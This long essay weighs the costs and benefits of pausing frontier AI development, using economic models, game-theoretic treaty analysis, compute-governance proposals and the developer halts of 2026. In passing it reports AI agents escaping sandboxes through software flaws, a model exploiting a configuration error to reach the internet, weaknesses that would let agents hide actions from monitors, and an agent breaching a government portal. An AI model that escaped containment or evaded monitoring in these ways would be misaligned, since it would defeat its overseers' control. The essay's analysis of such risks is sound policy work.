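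Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei never says whether he would want a full pause if every relevant party joined it. The question is fair because such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states. Amodei's case against pausing would then rest on AI's benefits and on his confidence that developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that confidence.

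Elon Musk supported Amodei but, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, thinks research is unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new abilities from the public. Withholding a model stops customers from misusing it but, like the duties that begin at release, would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

### The price of a year's delay

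Suppose AI would add one percentage point to yearly growth in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of the American one. If an industry-wide pause delays that extra growth by a year, output is 1% lower than it would have been, a loss of about $300 billion a year until the economy catches up.

If the gap closes after five years, the total is $1.5 trillion. If it never closes, the loss is worth $4.3 trillion today at a 7% discount rate and $10 trillion at 3%, even if the economy didn't otherwise grow. A six-month pause would cost half as much. A short pause that leaves a permanent gap can therefore cost more than a long one from which the industry recovers quickly. Some recovery is likely, since chip factories would keep working and developers would restart with more computing power than they had when they stopped.

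One percentage point is a guess. If AI added ten points, as some of its developers hope, a year's delay would cost about $3 trillion for each year the gap lasted. But a pause in training delays only part of the benefit, because many businesses are still learning to use the models they already have. A moratorium on data centres would delay more of the benefit, since companies need chips to run existing models as well as to train new ones.

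If a catastrophe would kill all Americans, a $1.5 trillion pause would break even by lowering its probability by about one in 2,600. The pause would still have to be worth its extra cost compared with cheaper safeguards.

A pause could do more harm by delaying medicine than by delaying output. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 300,000 more deaths, a loss of about $3.5 trillion at the Department of Transportation's value of $11.8 million per life. That estimate is probably too high for a pause in training alone, because researchers could keep using existing models to look for drugs, and clinical trials take years however quickly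 a drug is discovered. A pause of a few weeks might not delay any treatment.

Stranded investment is money already spent on equipment that a pause makes less useful. If a company has $20 billion of chips that lose their value over five years, each idle month costs it about $330 million, but few chips need to stand idle. Under the 2023 letter, companies could have used them to serve customers, losing only the difference between what the chips earned that way and what they would have earned in training. The loss on half-built data centres is worse because nobody can use them. If the owners' shares fall because profits will come later, that loss is largely the lost output counted again, so an accurate total can't include both in full.

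The burdens would fall unevenly. People who are seriously ill now would lose most, and a later boom can't compensate those who die before it. Investors and construction workers would lose money. Some workers would keep jobs that AI would otherwise take over, giving them another year of wages and time to retrain.

Companies might lose less from a pause than they claim. A company that stops alone gives its rivals a chance to overtake it, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a growing consensus that none can risk doing so. If all of them slow down together, each keeps its place and spends less on the race. A Financial Times column reprinted as The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* lists this benefit among the reasons to suspect the companies' motives, along with the hope of forming a "cosy cartel". The column still supports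 a slowdown, because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge and hard to contain. A government that agreed could address the suspicion by setting the terms of the slowdown itself.

### What the time is for

A pause does not by itself make existing models safer, so its value depends on what people do in the meantime. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to run their operations better, improve alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), learn to see what happens inside a model, and test more thoroughly. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

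Amodei also thinks the 2023 letter came too early for a pause to help much with alignment research. The models of that time could hardly deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, and he compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. His argument therefore supports a pause now, perhaps more than he would like, but it also implies that a pause is worth only as much as the research it allows.

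Some of the useful work that could be done during a pause doesn't require a breakthrough in alignment. The economics blog Noahpinion mentions that pacing could allow time for better security at biological laboratories, and a government could use a year to improve DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment. These measures would help against engineered epidemics but do little about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

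If nobody uses the time well, a pause mostly postpones the danger. Suppose the next generation of models has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. If researchers learn nothing during a year-long pause, the public pays $300 billion or more to face the same 2% chance a year later.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this trade-off. His imaginary laboratory divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research, which builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. In his model, danger comes both from running a capable model and from training a more capable one. A slower pace adds months of running dangerous models and doesn't change the danger of each step up in capability, so it helps only if safety research reduces danger by more than the extra months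 add.

The value of pausing for one month, followed by the same development as before, is

$$m A - w,$$

where $A$ is the danger that still lies ahead, $m$ is the rate at which a month of safety research reduces it, and $w$ is the danger of running the current model for that extra month. If the research achieves nothing, $m$ is zero and the pause only adds $w$.

Gan takes his numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats the best experts at virtually everything, and there is a 75% chance that people irreversibly lose control along the way. In the model's units, 75% corresponds to a danger of 1.386. At the start, with safety research at its usual level, a month's pause is worth

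$$0.086 \times 1.386 - 0.002 \approx 0.117,$$

so it removes about a twelfth of the total danger. By month 16 the value has turned negative. Most of the steps are over by then, little danger remains for new knowledge to reduce, and the model that the laboratory would be running during the pause has become dangerous itself.

In Gan's model, pausing for a year at the very start and moving the computing power for capability research to safety cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Gan had to assume most of this result, so it is weaker evidence for an early pause than it looks. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so he set its productivity to make a simpler year-long pause cut the risk from 75% to 40%, which is what the AI Futures Project guessed a strict safety regime would achieve.

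The 75% starting risk is also far above most estimates. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. If it were 10% and the rest of the model stayed the same, the same pause would cut it to a little over 1%, a reduction of about nine percentage points instead of 60. That is still a very large reduction for a year's delay.

Gan's more useful finding is that rules that delay development late lower risk much less reliably than two alternatives. He tested the rules in ten versions of the model, with different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers lowered the risk by 15 to 71 points, and a pause that moved research capacity into safety lowered it by 21 to 68. One late-delay rule made laboratories do their research with older models, and its effect ranged from a 12-point rise in risk to a 36-point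 fall. A limit on monthly risk, which slows a laboratory only once its models have become dangerous, ranged from a 24-point rise to a 74-point fall. Late delay does lower the risk in some versions, for instance when stronger models make safety research much more productive.

Amodei's point about bacteria is an argument for this kind of waiting. Gan tested a version in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. Even on these assumptions, which favour waiting, starting a year's pause at the best time, after about nine months, lowers the risk only to 27%, compared with 30% from pausing at once. A government would also have to know which month of the 18 it was in, and people can't agree whether the 18 months have begun.

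If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and the rule about older models raises it by 16.8. A year's pause at the start still lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because computing power quadruples during the year and the laboratory then moves through the most dangerous stages faster. Under the same assumptions, the pause delays the laboratory's finish by only about five months. Gan admits that rushing could be more dangerous than his model assumes, in which case an early pause might raise the risk.

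In the scenario, safety work reduces the value that customers receive. The most cautious plan that Gan examines eliminates all of that value in the first two years and 13% of it over five years. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, another plan reduces the losses to about half the value over two years and 4% over five. Gan doesn't convert these losses into the same units as the risk, so his model can't show whether the pause is worth it.

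### How much risk is the upside worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones expresses extinction risk as an equivalent loss of consumption. In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of human extinction. Society can stop whenever it likes and keep what it has gained. He values a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption, so a 1% risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Because the gain is 10%, society goes ahead. At a 2% yearly risk, the equivalent loss would be 12%, and society would never start.

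As people get richer, another year of life becomes worth more to them relative to more consumption. If AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% annual risk of extinction, they should stop it once a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on how fast the benefits of extra money diminish. If each doubling of income is equally welcome, they should let AI continue for 40 years, by which time they will be 55 times as rich and will have run a 33% risk of extinction. If the benefits diminish faster, so that wellbeing can never rise above a certain ceiling, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a pause because one of them cares much less about becoming very rich.

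Jones's cautious people accept much more risk when the benefit is medical progress, because they are then risking lives to save lives. Suppose everyone has a 1% chance of dying each year and values future years 1% less for each year of waiting. A person's future is then worth 50 years of life today. If AI halved the death rate, that figure would rise to about 67, and it would be rational to accept up to a 25% chance of immediate death for that gain. Jones finds that risks of about this size can be acceptable even to people who would accept almost no risk for money.

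Jones's model fits a moratorium better than a pause. In it, stopping ends both the danger and the growth for good, and the yearly risk stays at 1% however long researchers work to reduce it. A pause that lowered the risk from 1% to 0.5% would be very attractive on Jones's figures, because society could still get the growth, with half the yearly risk.

Nick Bostrom pushes the medical argument furthest, in the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people alive today and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal, since everyone alive will die of something. If superintelligence could keep people as healthy as 20-year-olds in rich countries, they might live for about 1,400 years. An average person now has about 40 left. Building it would raise life expectancy unless the chance of catastrophe were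 above 97%, since

$$1 - \frac{40}{1400} \approx 0.97.$$

The 97% figure comes from comparing superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. A pause only delays superintelligence, so the bar for justifying one is far lower. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year. Suppose superintelligence would prevent all of those deaths but has a 20% chance of killing everyone. A year's delay then raises the expected number of survivors if it cuts that chance by more than about 0.6 percentage points. In Gan's scenario, an early pause exceeds this threshold a hundredfold, but a pause during which researchers learned nothing would not meet it.

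Bostrom accepts that some delay can be worthwhile. Under many of the assumptions he considers, the best course is to develop AI quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety work may advance fastest during that pause because researchers can study the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good, partly because unused computing power could accumulate and make the next stage of development very fast.

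In Gan's model, a pause just before the end of development protects little if most of the danger arises earlier, and a laboratory that waits must already be able to keep its most capable model under control. Bostrom's plan works best if a finished system is fairly safe until someone releases it. The Hugging Face attack is evidence against that assumption.

The strongest reply is Bostrom's own *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued there that, for someone who counts all the people who might ever live, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. Even among people alive now, some would refuse to accept a large chance of extinction in exchange for a much longer life, and many would doubt that anyone will live for 1,400 years. If AI saved only a tenth of those who die each year,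 a year's delay would need to cut the risk by only about 0.06 percentage points to be worthwhile.

### The company halts of 2026

Three halts at the leading developers give some idea of what short pauses cost and achieve. OpenAI halted for two weeks in August after the Hugging Face attack. It halted again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access.

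| Halt | What stopped | Length | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Training that prepares the newest models for release | Two weeks | Ended |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November | Main training run for the next model | At least six weeks | Due to end in January 2027 |

OpenAI used its September halt to test its defences by setting teams of agents to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, OpenAI fixed these flaws, blocked internet access more tightly and improved its monitoring. The work also helped outsiders, because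 one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on, and its makers have since released a corrected version (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

The eleven-day halt therefore led to several specific repairs, which is more than most advocates of a long pause can promise. Short pauses suit containment work because engineers can look for holes and close them. But the evidence is incomplete. Earlier in the year, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all those affecting its main safeguards, but the two organisations have not verified this. Nobody learned from the halt how to make a model that doesn't try to escape.

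Anthropic's delay has a different purpose. The company moved the start of its next main training run from November to January to protect the model's weights better and improve alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that the company will extend it if necessary. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News adds that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, many of them from training teams, and is moving more than 100 others. This resembles the kind of pause that does best in Gan's model, in which a laboratory shifts resources to safety instead of merely waiting.

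The cost is harder to see. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic released new models on 9 November and that its shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, although index funds also had to buy them that day. Customers have hardly noticed the delay so far because the model it affects wasn't due for some time, so any loss to Anthropic will show up in 2027.

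Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word for the original date. Tech Trenches accepts that there was some delay, because the company had already disclosed one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic also told investors there that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce revenue. Anthropic gave up more than it did in that delay by holding back its Mythos model from February to June, a decision the same post describes. Amodei later wrote that this had probably used up a large part of a lead of several months.

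Governments have imposed halts too. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, as Fortune reports. Customers immediately lost access to the two Anthropic models, whereas a halt in training would have let them keep using the models they already had.

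## Could a pause hold, or would it add to the danger?

Each of the 2026 halts involved a single company and lasted weeks. A pause across a whole country, or several, would be large enough to create dangers of its own, and the side-risk test requires regulators to count them. A less careful rival might take the lead. Chips and ideas might pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended. Developers might continue in secret, and governments might need dangerous powers to stop them.

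### When a rival keeps going

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that a ban in one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues note in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026). The size of the advantage depends on how far behind China is. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think the nearest Chinese company would need around six months to catch up if the United States stopped alone. In 2026 the AI Futures Project assumed an American lead of four to eight months.

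Both figures are judgements, not measurements. Comparing released models wouldn't settle the matter, because companies hold some back, as Anthropic did with Mythos. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

A six-month lead needn't run out in six months. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, extends his model of a single laboratory to two countries. The follower advances through its own research and by picking up the leader's ideas, which economists call diffusion. Once the leader stops, there is less and less left to copy, so the follower slows down as it gets closer. Suppose its own research runs at a steady speed $a$, the gap is $G$, and diffusion closes a share $\delta$ of the remaining gap each month. It then catches up after

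$$T = \frac{1}{\delta}\ln\left(1 + \frac{\delta G}{a}\right)$$

months. In Gan's main example, research also speeds up over time. The follower starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from diffusion, and takes 12 months to catch a halted leader.

However, the 12-month figure is an input. Gan took it from the AI Futures Project, along with the six-month lead, and worked out how much diffusion the two figures would imply. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and copied nothing, it would catch up in 4.4 months.

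If both countries race, the chance of a catastrophe in either one is 80%. If the leader pauses for 12 months and spends the time on safety research, the chance falls to 29%. For both figures, Gan assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by blocking the other's systems. If the follower instead carries on to the end and faces the same dangers itself, the pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%.

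Milder rules can do worse than a full halt. Gan's limit on monthly risk cuts the leader's risk from 75% to 65% when the leader has no rival, but raises global risk from 80% to 97% when a rival is racing. The leader slows down just when its models are most capable, and the follower catches up. Both countries then spend months running dangerous systems.

The leader can avoid this by slowing down early without stopping completely. In Gan's main example, the leader stays ahead and cuts the global risk to 41% by spending 5% of its computing power on capability research, instead of 50%, and 25% on safety. It could also halve the rate at which others copy it, which would let it pause alone for about 15 months and cut the risk to 18%.

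### When chips and ideas pile up

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whether or not anyone is training models. Quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. After a one-year pause at the start, the 18 months of full-speed development in his scenario would shrink to about 11, and after a two-year pause to about six and a half. Governments would have much less time to notice trouble and respond.

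In the model, longer pauses are still safer, and a three-year pause by both countries leaves only a 2.3% risk, partly because safety researchers keep learning throughout. But Gan also assumes that a step up in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. People who fear a sudden jump would reject that assumption, so his figures can't reassure them.

A treaty could reduce the pile-up by limiting chip production, as Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues propose in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Companies might also order fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them, a response that Gan's model leaves out. And governments could end the pause by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs.

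Ideas are harder to limit than chips. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a run of $10^{24}$ operations three years into a pause would achieve as much as one of $2.7 \times 10^{25}$ does now. A fixed limit on compute would gradually allow frontier training to resume. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, a much more intrusive rule than a limit on chips.

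### How long could two rivals keep an agreement?

Gan also asks when two countries would both keep to a pause in which they stop improving their models for 36 months but continue safety research. In arbitrary units, each gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances in secret and gets away with it receives 3.2, while the one that waited gets 0.6, so each has an incentive to cheat.

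If inspectors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both end up with 1.0. With a probability $p$ of timely discovery, cheating is worth

$$1.0\,p + 3.2\,(1-p),$$

which falls to 2.5, the value of complying, when $p$ is about 32%. Inspectors don't have to be nearly certain of catching a cheat to make cheating a bad bet.

But the time they have keeps shrinking. Because compute grows during the pause, a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. To catch a frozen leader, it would need 12 months if it started at the beginning of the pause, 8.6 months if it started a year in, and 5.7 months if it started after two years, even though the visible gap between the two countries stays the same. Inspectors then have to look harder to keep the same 32% chance, which raises the cost of inspection. Neither country will accept a cost above the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.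 In the main example, the cost reaches that limit in month 18.9, when the catch-up time has dropped to 6.9 months.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
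| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The two are equals, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and copies nothing | It can't start |

Gan chose the payoffs and the price of monitoring for illustration, and he says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control. His model, which produces the 18.9 months, is therefore best read as showing the direction of each factor's effect. The 18.9 months is far shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China stop in 2035 and restart in 2040.

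The payoffs are based on fairly mild dangers: a 10% risk of catastrophe if both comply and 40% if both race. When Gan uses the 80% risk of catastrophe from a race in his scenario, the agreement holds only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before that, a race would be so deadly that the leader would rather tolerate cheating than restart, and the follower knows it. If the leader's own risk without a pause is 25% instead of 75%, the agreement lasts about three days at the baseline cost of monitoring, because neither country gains enough from it to cover that cost.

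A 32% chance of discovery also means a country that cheats anyway succeeds about two times in three. Governments that fear a catastrophe would want a higher chance of discovery. Limiting a cheat's chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either country in the example would pay for.

Gan's model may be too pessimistic in one respect. It treats the leader as having lost once the follower surpasses the leader's frozen AI models. Yet in his simulation, a leader that pauses for the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches the most advanced AI first, because its research is much faster once it restarts. The follower therefore gains little by cheating if all that matters is who gets there first, but Gan's assumption is right if the follower could use a temporary lead to attack or coerce.

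### When is a moratorium in a state's own interest?

Roussel and colleagues make a more hopeful case. In their model, two countries choose once between racing, which carries a 15% risk of losing control of superintelligence if the racer wins, and pausing, which carries none. If the rival pauses, pausing is the better choice when

$$C \ge \frac{W}{1-s}\left(1 - e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\right)q - 1.$$

Here $C$ is the harm from losing control, relative to the value of winning safely, which is set to 1. The winner's advantage $W$ runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the loser gets nothing. The risk from racing is $1-s$, or 0.15. The symbol $\sigma$ measures uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, and $q$ is the chance that the rival would win if both behaved alike.

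Suppose two hostile countries are evenly matched and fairly sure superintelligence is possible ($W = 1$, $\sigma = 0.1$, $q = 0.5$). Each should pause alongside the other if losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If losing control would be at least about 8.9 times as bad, each should pause even while the other races. Between those values, both prefer a joint pause to a race, but each will pause only if it trusts the other to do the same.

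If one country is ahead and would win 88% of the time, it should join a joint pause whatever the harm from losing control, and should pause even alone once that harm exceeds about 1.4. The country behind should race against a paused leader until the harm reaches about 3.6. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the other country tries to overtake it, which is the outcome that opponents of a lone American pause expect.

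The death of all Americans would be a loss of $3.9 quadrillion, which is more than 8.9 times the value of winning unless winning is worth over $440 trillion, about 15 years of American output. A government that believed the risk of extinction was 15%, and valued lives as its own agencies do, could therefore rationally stop even if China didn't. The dispute is mostly over whether governments believe the risk is anywhere near that high.

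Roussel and colleagues think they increasingly do, and cite public letters, surveys and official steps such as the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023. But one of their examples, Biden's executive order on AI, has been revoked, and Trump's promise never to stifle the technology is evidence against their view. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

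The model also makes pausing unusually attractive. In it, a country that pauses faces no risk from its own systems and may still end up with superintelligence, so "pausing" amounts to careful development that always works. A moratorium that could last for decades would offer a country less. And the model leaves out the secret cheating that limits Gan's agreements, because each country chooses once and can see what the other does.

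### Enforcing a ceiling on training compute

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have published a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and require official approval and monitoring for those above $10^{22}$. The ban would cover a run the size of DeepSeek-R1's, which took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations. They defend the limit by arguing that nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous, though they expect negotiators to adjust the numbers.

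Governments would first have to find the chips that already exist, using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuing physical access and would check whether the chips were training new models or only running existing ones.

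At the H100 speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ operations, so a small group couldn't secretly break the ban by staying under the limit. A hundred such groups that linked their chips without losing speed would need only 18 days. Repeating a frontier run of $10^{26}$ operations within a year would take about 8,000 H100s, or roughly $250 million of hardware. A government could easily afford that, but the chips would need a large building and a lot of electricity, which inspectors and satellites can look for.

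Thierer's example of Soviet cheating on the Biological Weapons Convention is a fair warning that countries might cheat on a pause. Hiding thousands of specialised chips is probably harder than hiding a biological laboratory, but hiding better algorithms is easier than either.

Chips could also enforce the ceiling themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, compare several methods and give estimates from 2024 and 2025 of how much research each still needed.

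| Method | Research still needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Licences that let a chip do a set amount of computing before an authority must renew them | Up to a year, using updates to the chip's built-in software | Skilled attackers could alter the software or forge licences |
| Limits on how many chips can work together | Under a year | Developers can spread training over loosely linked clusters |
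| Encryption that stops anyone running a finished model without permission | One to five years | Does nothing about misuse by the developer itself |
| A sealed supervisor processor that counts a chip's operations and can shut it down | Several years | Developers could split one large run into many small ones |

The methods closest to ready are the easiest to defeat. Google DeepMind researchers showed in 2025 that developers could train large models with about a hundredth of the communication between chips previously needed, which undermines limits on linking chips. Governments that wanted a ceiling soon would have to rely mainly on registers, inspectors and cameras. They already have the technical means, but inspectors in a rival's data centres might also learn its secrets, and neither the United States nor China has agreed to admit inspectors.

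### The powers that enforcement needs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge in a single sentence that their treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaking sensitive information and create "some pathways for authoritarian risk". They think the current course is riskier, because advanced AI could give a government or company tools for mass surveillance and propaganda. Critics who worry about Bostrom's surveillance proposals can fairly ask for a fuller discussion of the treaty's risks.

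At the low rental price that Heim and Koessler assumed, $10^{22}$ operations would cost about $7,000. Officials would have to approve experiments that a university department, or even a keen amateur, could afford. The ban on research is more intrusive, because inspectors can count chips, but to find forbidden ideas they have to interview scientists and encourage colleagues to inform on them. Members would use sanctions to put pressure on countries outside the treaty and could "disrupt" dangerous projects if necessary, which might start a conflict with a nuclear-armed country.

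Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an authority could refuse to renew a chip's licence if the chip moved to a prohibited country or a disallowed user obtained it. A government could misuse that power to shut down a foreign competitor or a domestic critic.

Some designs reduce these dangers. A supervisor processor could prove that a chip has stayed within its limit without revealing what it computed, and several parties could hold the keys jointly so that none could act alone. Neither safeguard exists yet at scale. A higher ceiling would need fewer powers to enforce, since only a handful of companies train models above $10^{26}$ operations, and governments could watch them without watching everyone else. But it would leave more dangerous models legal, and better methods would make them more capable every year.

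### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The US and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI, but not about stopping it. They held a first discussion in September 2026 during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, along with a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one refers to AI throughout.

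The announcement gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that it didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Cross-border breaches of this kind are no longer hypothetical, since Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal. But Triolo adds that both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents. In the United States, only some states require this.

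The next round of talks was due by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before that month's summit in Shenzhen that the dialogue would cover testing methods for advanced models, human control and incident alerts, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. At the summit on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" without saying what they are. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

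None of the announced terms limits training or lets in inspectors. McGuire thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. An incident channel could still make later agreements easier, because two governments that have exchanged accurate reports about small accidents have some reason to believe each other about larger ones.

### Pausing alone or together

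Gan's two-country model gives these chances of a catastrophe somewhere in the world:

| | If the first country to finish ends the danger | If both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| The leader pauses alone for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |

If the first country to finish ends the danger, a 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% risk, only slightly below the 29% left if the leader pauses alone. Pausing alone then looks more cost-effective, since Americans lose about the same growth either way and a joint pause adds the cost of inspections. But pausing alone uses up the leader's entire lead, leaving no time to respond if the follower moves faster than expected. A joint pause is worth its extra cost mainly because it can last longer, and a second year cuts the risk from 27% to 7%.

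If both countries finish, the US-only pause fails the cost-effectiveness test badly, because Americans would bear the whole cost for a five-percentage-point reduction. Sunstein's qualification about burdens also counts against it, since foreign developers would gain from American restraint. Thierer is then largely right that pauses are futile because other countries won't join.

Short pauses pass the side-risk test much more easily than long ones. A unilateral halt of six weeks would use up at most about a quarter of a six-month lead. By Gan's figures, a unilateral moratorium with no end date would give the follower the lead after a year, and if the follower is less careful, no plausible reduction in risk at home would make up for that. Joint pauses avoid this problem but create risks of secret cheating and oppressive enforcement, both of which grow as the pause gets longer and the ceiling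 gets stricter.

Sharing safety research could help whether or not China pauses. If both countries finish, the risk in the model is 94% after a lone American pause, because the follower does only half as much safety research as the leader normally does. If the follower matched the leader's normal rate, the risk would be 62%. If it continued its own research and also adopted half of what the leader learned, the risk would be 47%. These figures depend on the same guesses as the rest of the model. But sharing needs no inspectors, and it could begin with the testing methods Bessent wants to discuss. The two countries would have to choose carefully what to share, since some safety research also makes models more useful.

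Export controls involve a harder trade-off, because they may give Washington slightly more time to pause alone but damage the trust it would need to pause jointly with China. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for restricting its chips, would extend the longest pause the leader could take alone from 12 months to about 13. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the American government restricted Chinese access to advanced chips and servers over the internet, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China threatened countermeasures, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expect the new curbs to strain the truce between the two countries.

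## Should strong measures wait for a trigger?

Governments could decide now what they would do about a given danger and act only if a trigger occurs, which is a middle course between pausing now and never pausing. The case for this rests on option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until they know more.

### Paying to keep a choice open

In the 2006 article that set out his catastrophe principle, Sunstein also proposed an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm of unknown size and likelihood should buy an "option" to prevent it later. An investor does something similar by paying a few dollars today for the right to buy a share at a fixed price next year, and loses only those dollars if the share price falls. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes the payment as a premium for freezing the status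 quo and staying flexible while new information comes in.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 2% chance that a new kind of AI system is dangerous, and will find out in a year. A dangerous system would do $100 trillion of damage unless someone stopped it. Stopping the system permanently would cost $1 trillion in lost benefits, whether it happens now or in a year. If the government does nothing until then, copies of the system will spread and nobody will be able to stop it. But the government can spend $10 billion now to hire inspectors, register the chips and protect the weights, so that a halt is still possible in a year.

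| Choice | Cost if the system is dangerous | Cost if it is harmless | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop now | $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Wait | $100 trillion | Nothing | $2 trillion |
| Prepare, then decide | $1.01 trillion | $10 billion | $30 billion |

Preparing is by far the cheapest option, because the government pays for a halt only in the one case in 50 that needs it. Being able to choose later is worth up to $980 billion in this example.

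The table assumes that the warning always comes in time and that the government always acts on it. If that happens with probability $w$, preparing costs on average

$$2{,}010 - 1{,}980\,w$$

billion dollars. This beats waiting if $w$ is above 0.5%, but it beats stopping now only if $w$ is above 51%. Preparing is therefore almost always better than doing nothing, and the hard question is how far to trust the warning. A government that can't put a figure on the danger can still use this comparison. If the warning works nine times in ten, stopping now is better only if the chance that the system is dangerous exceeds about 9%.

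### Precaution has irreversible costs too

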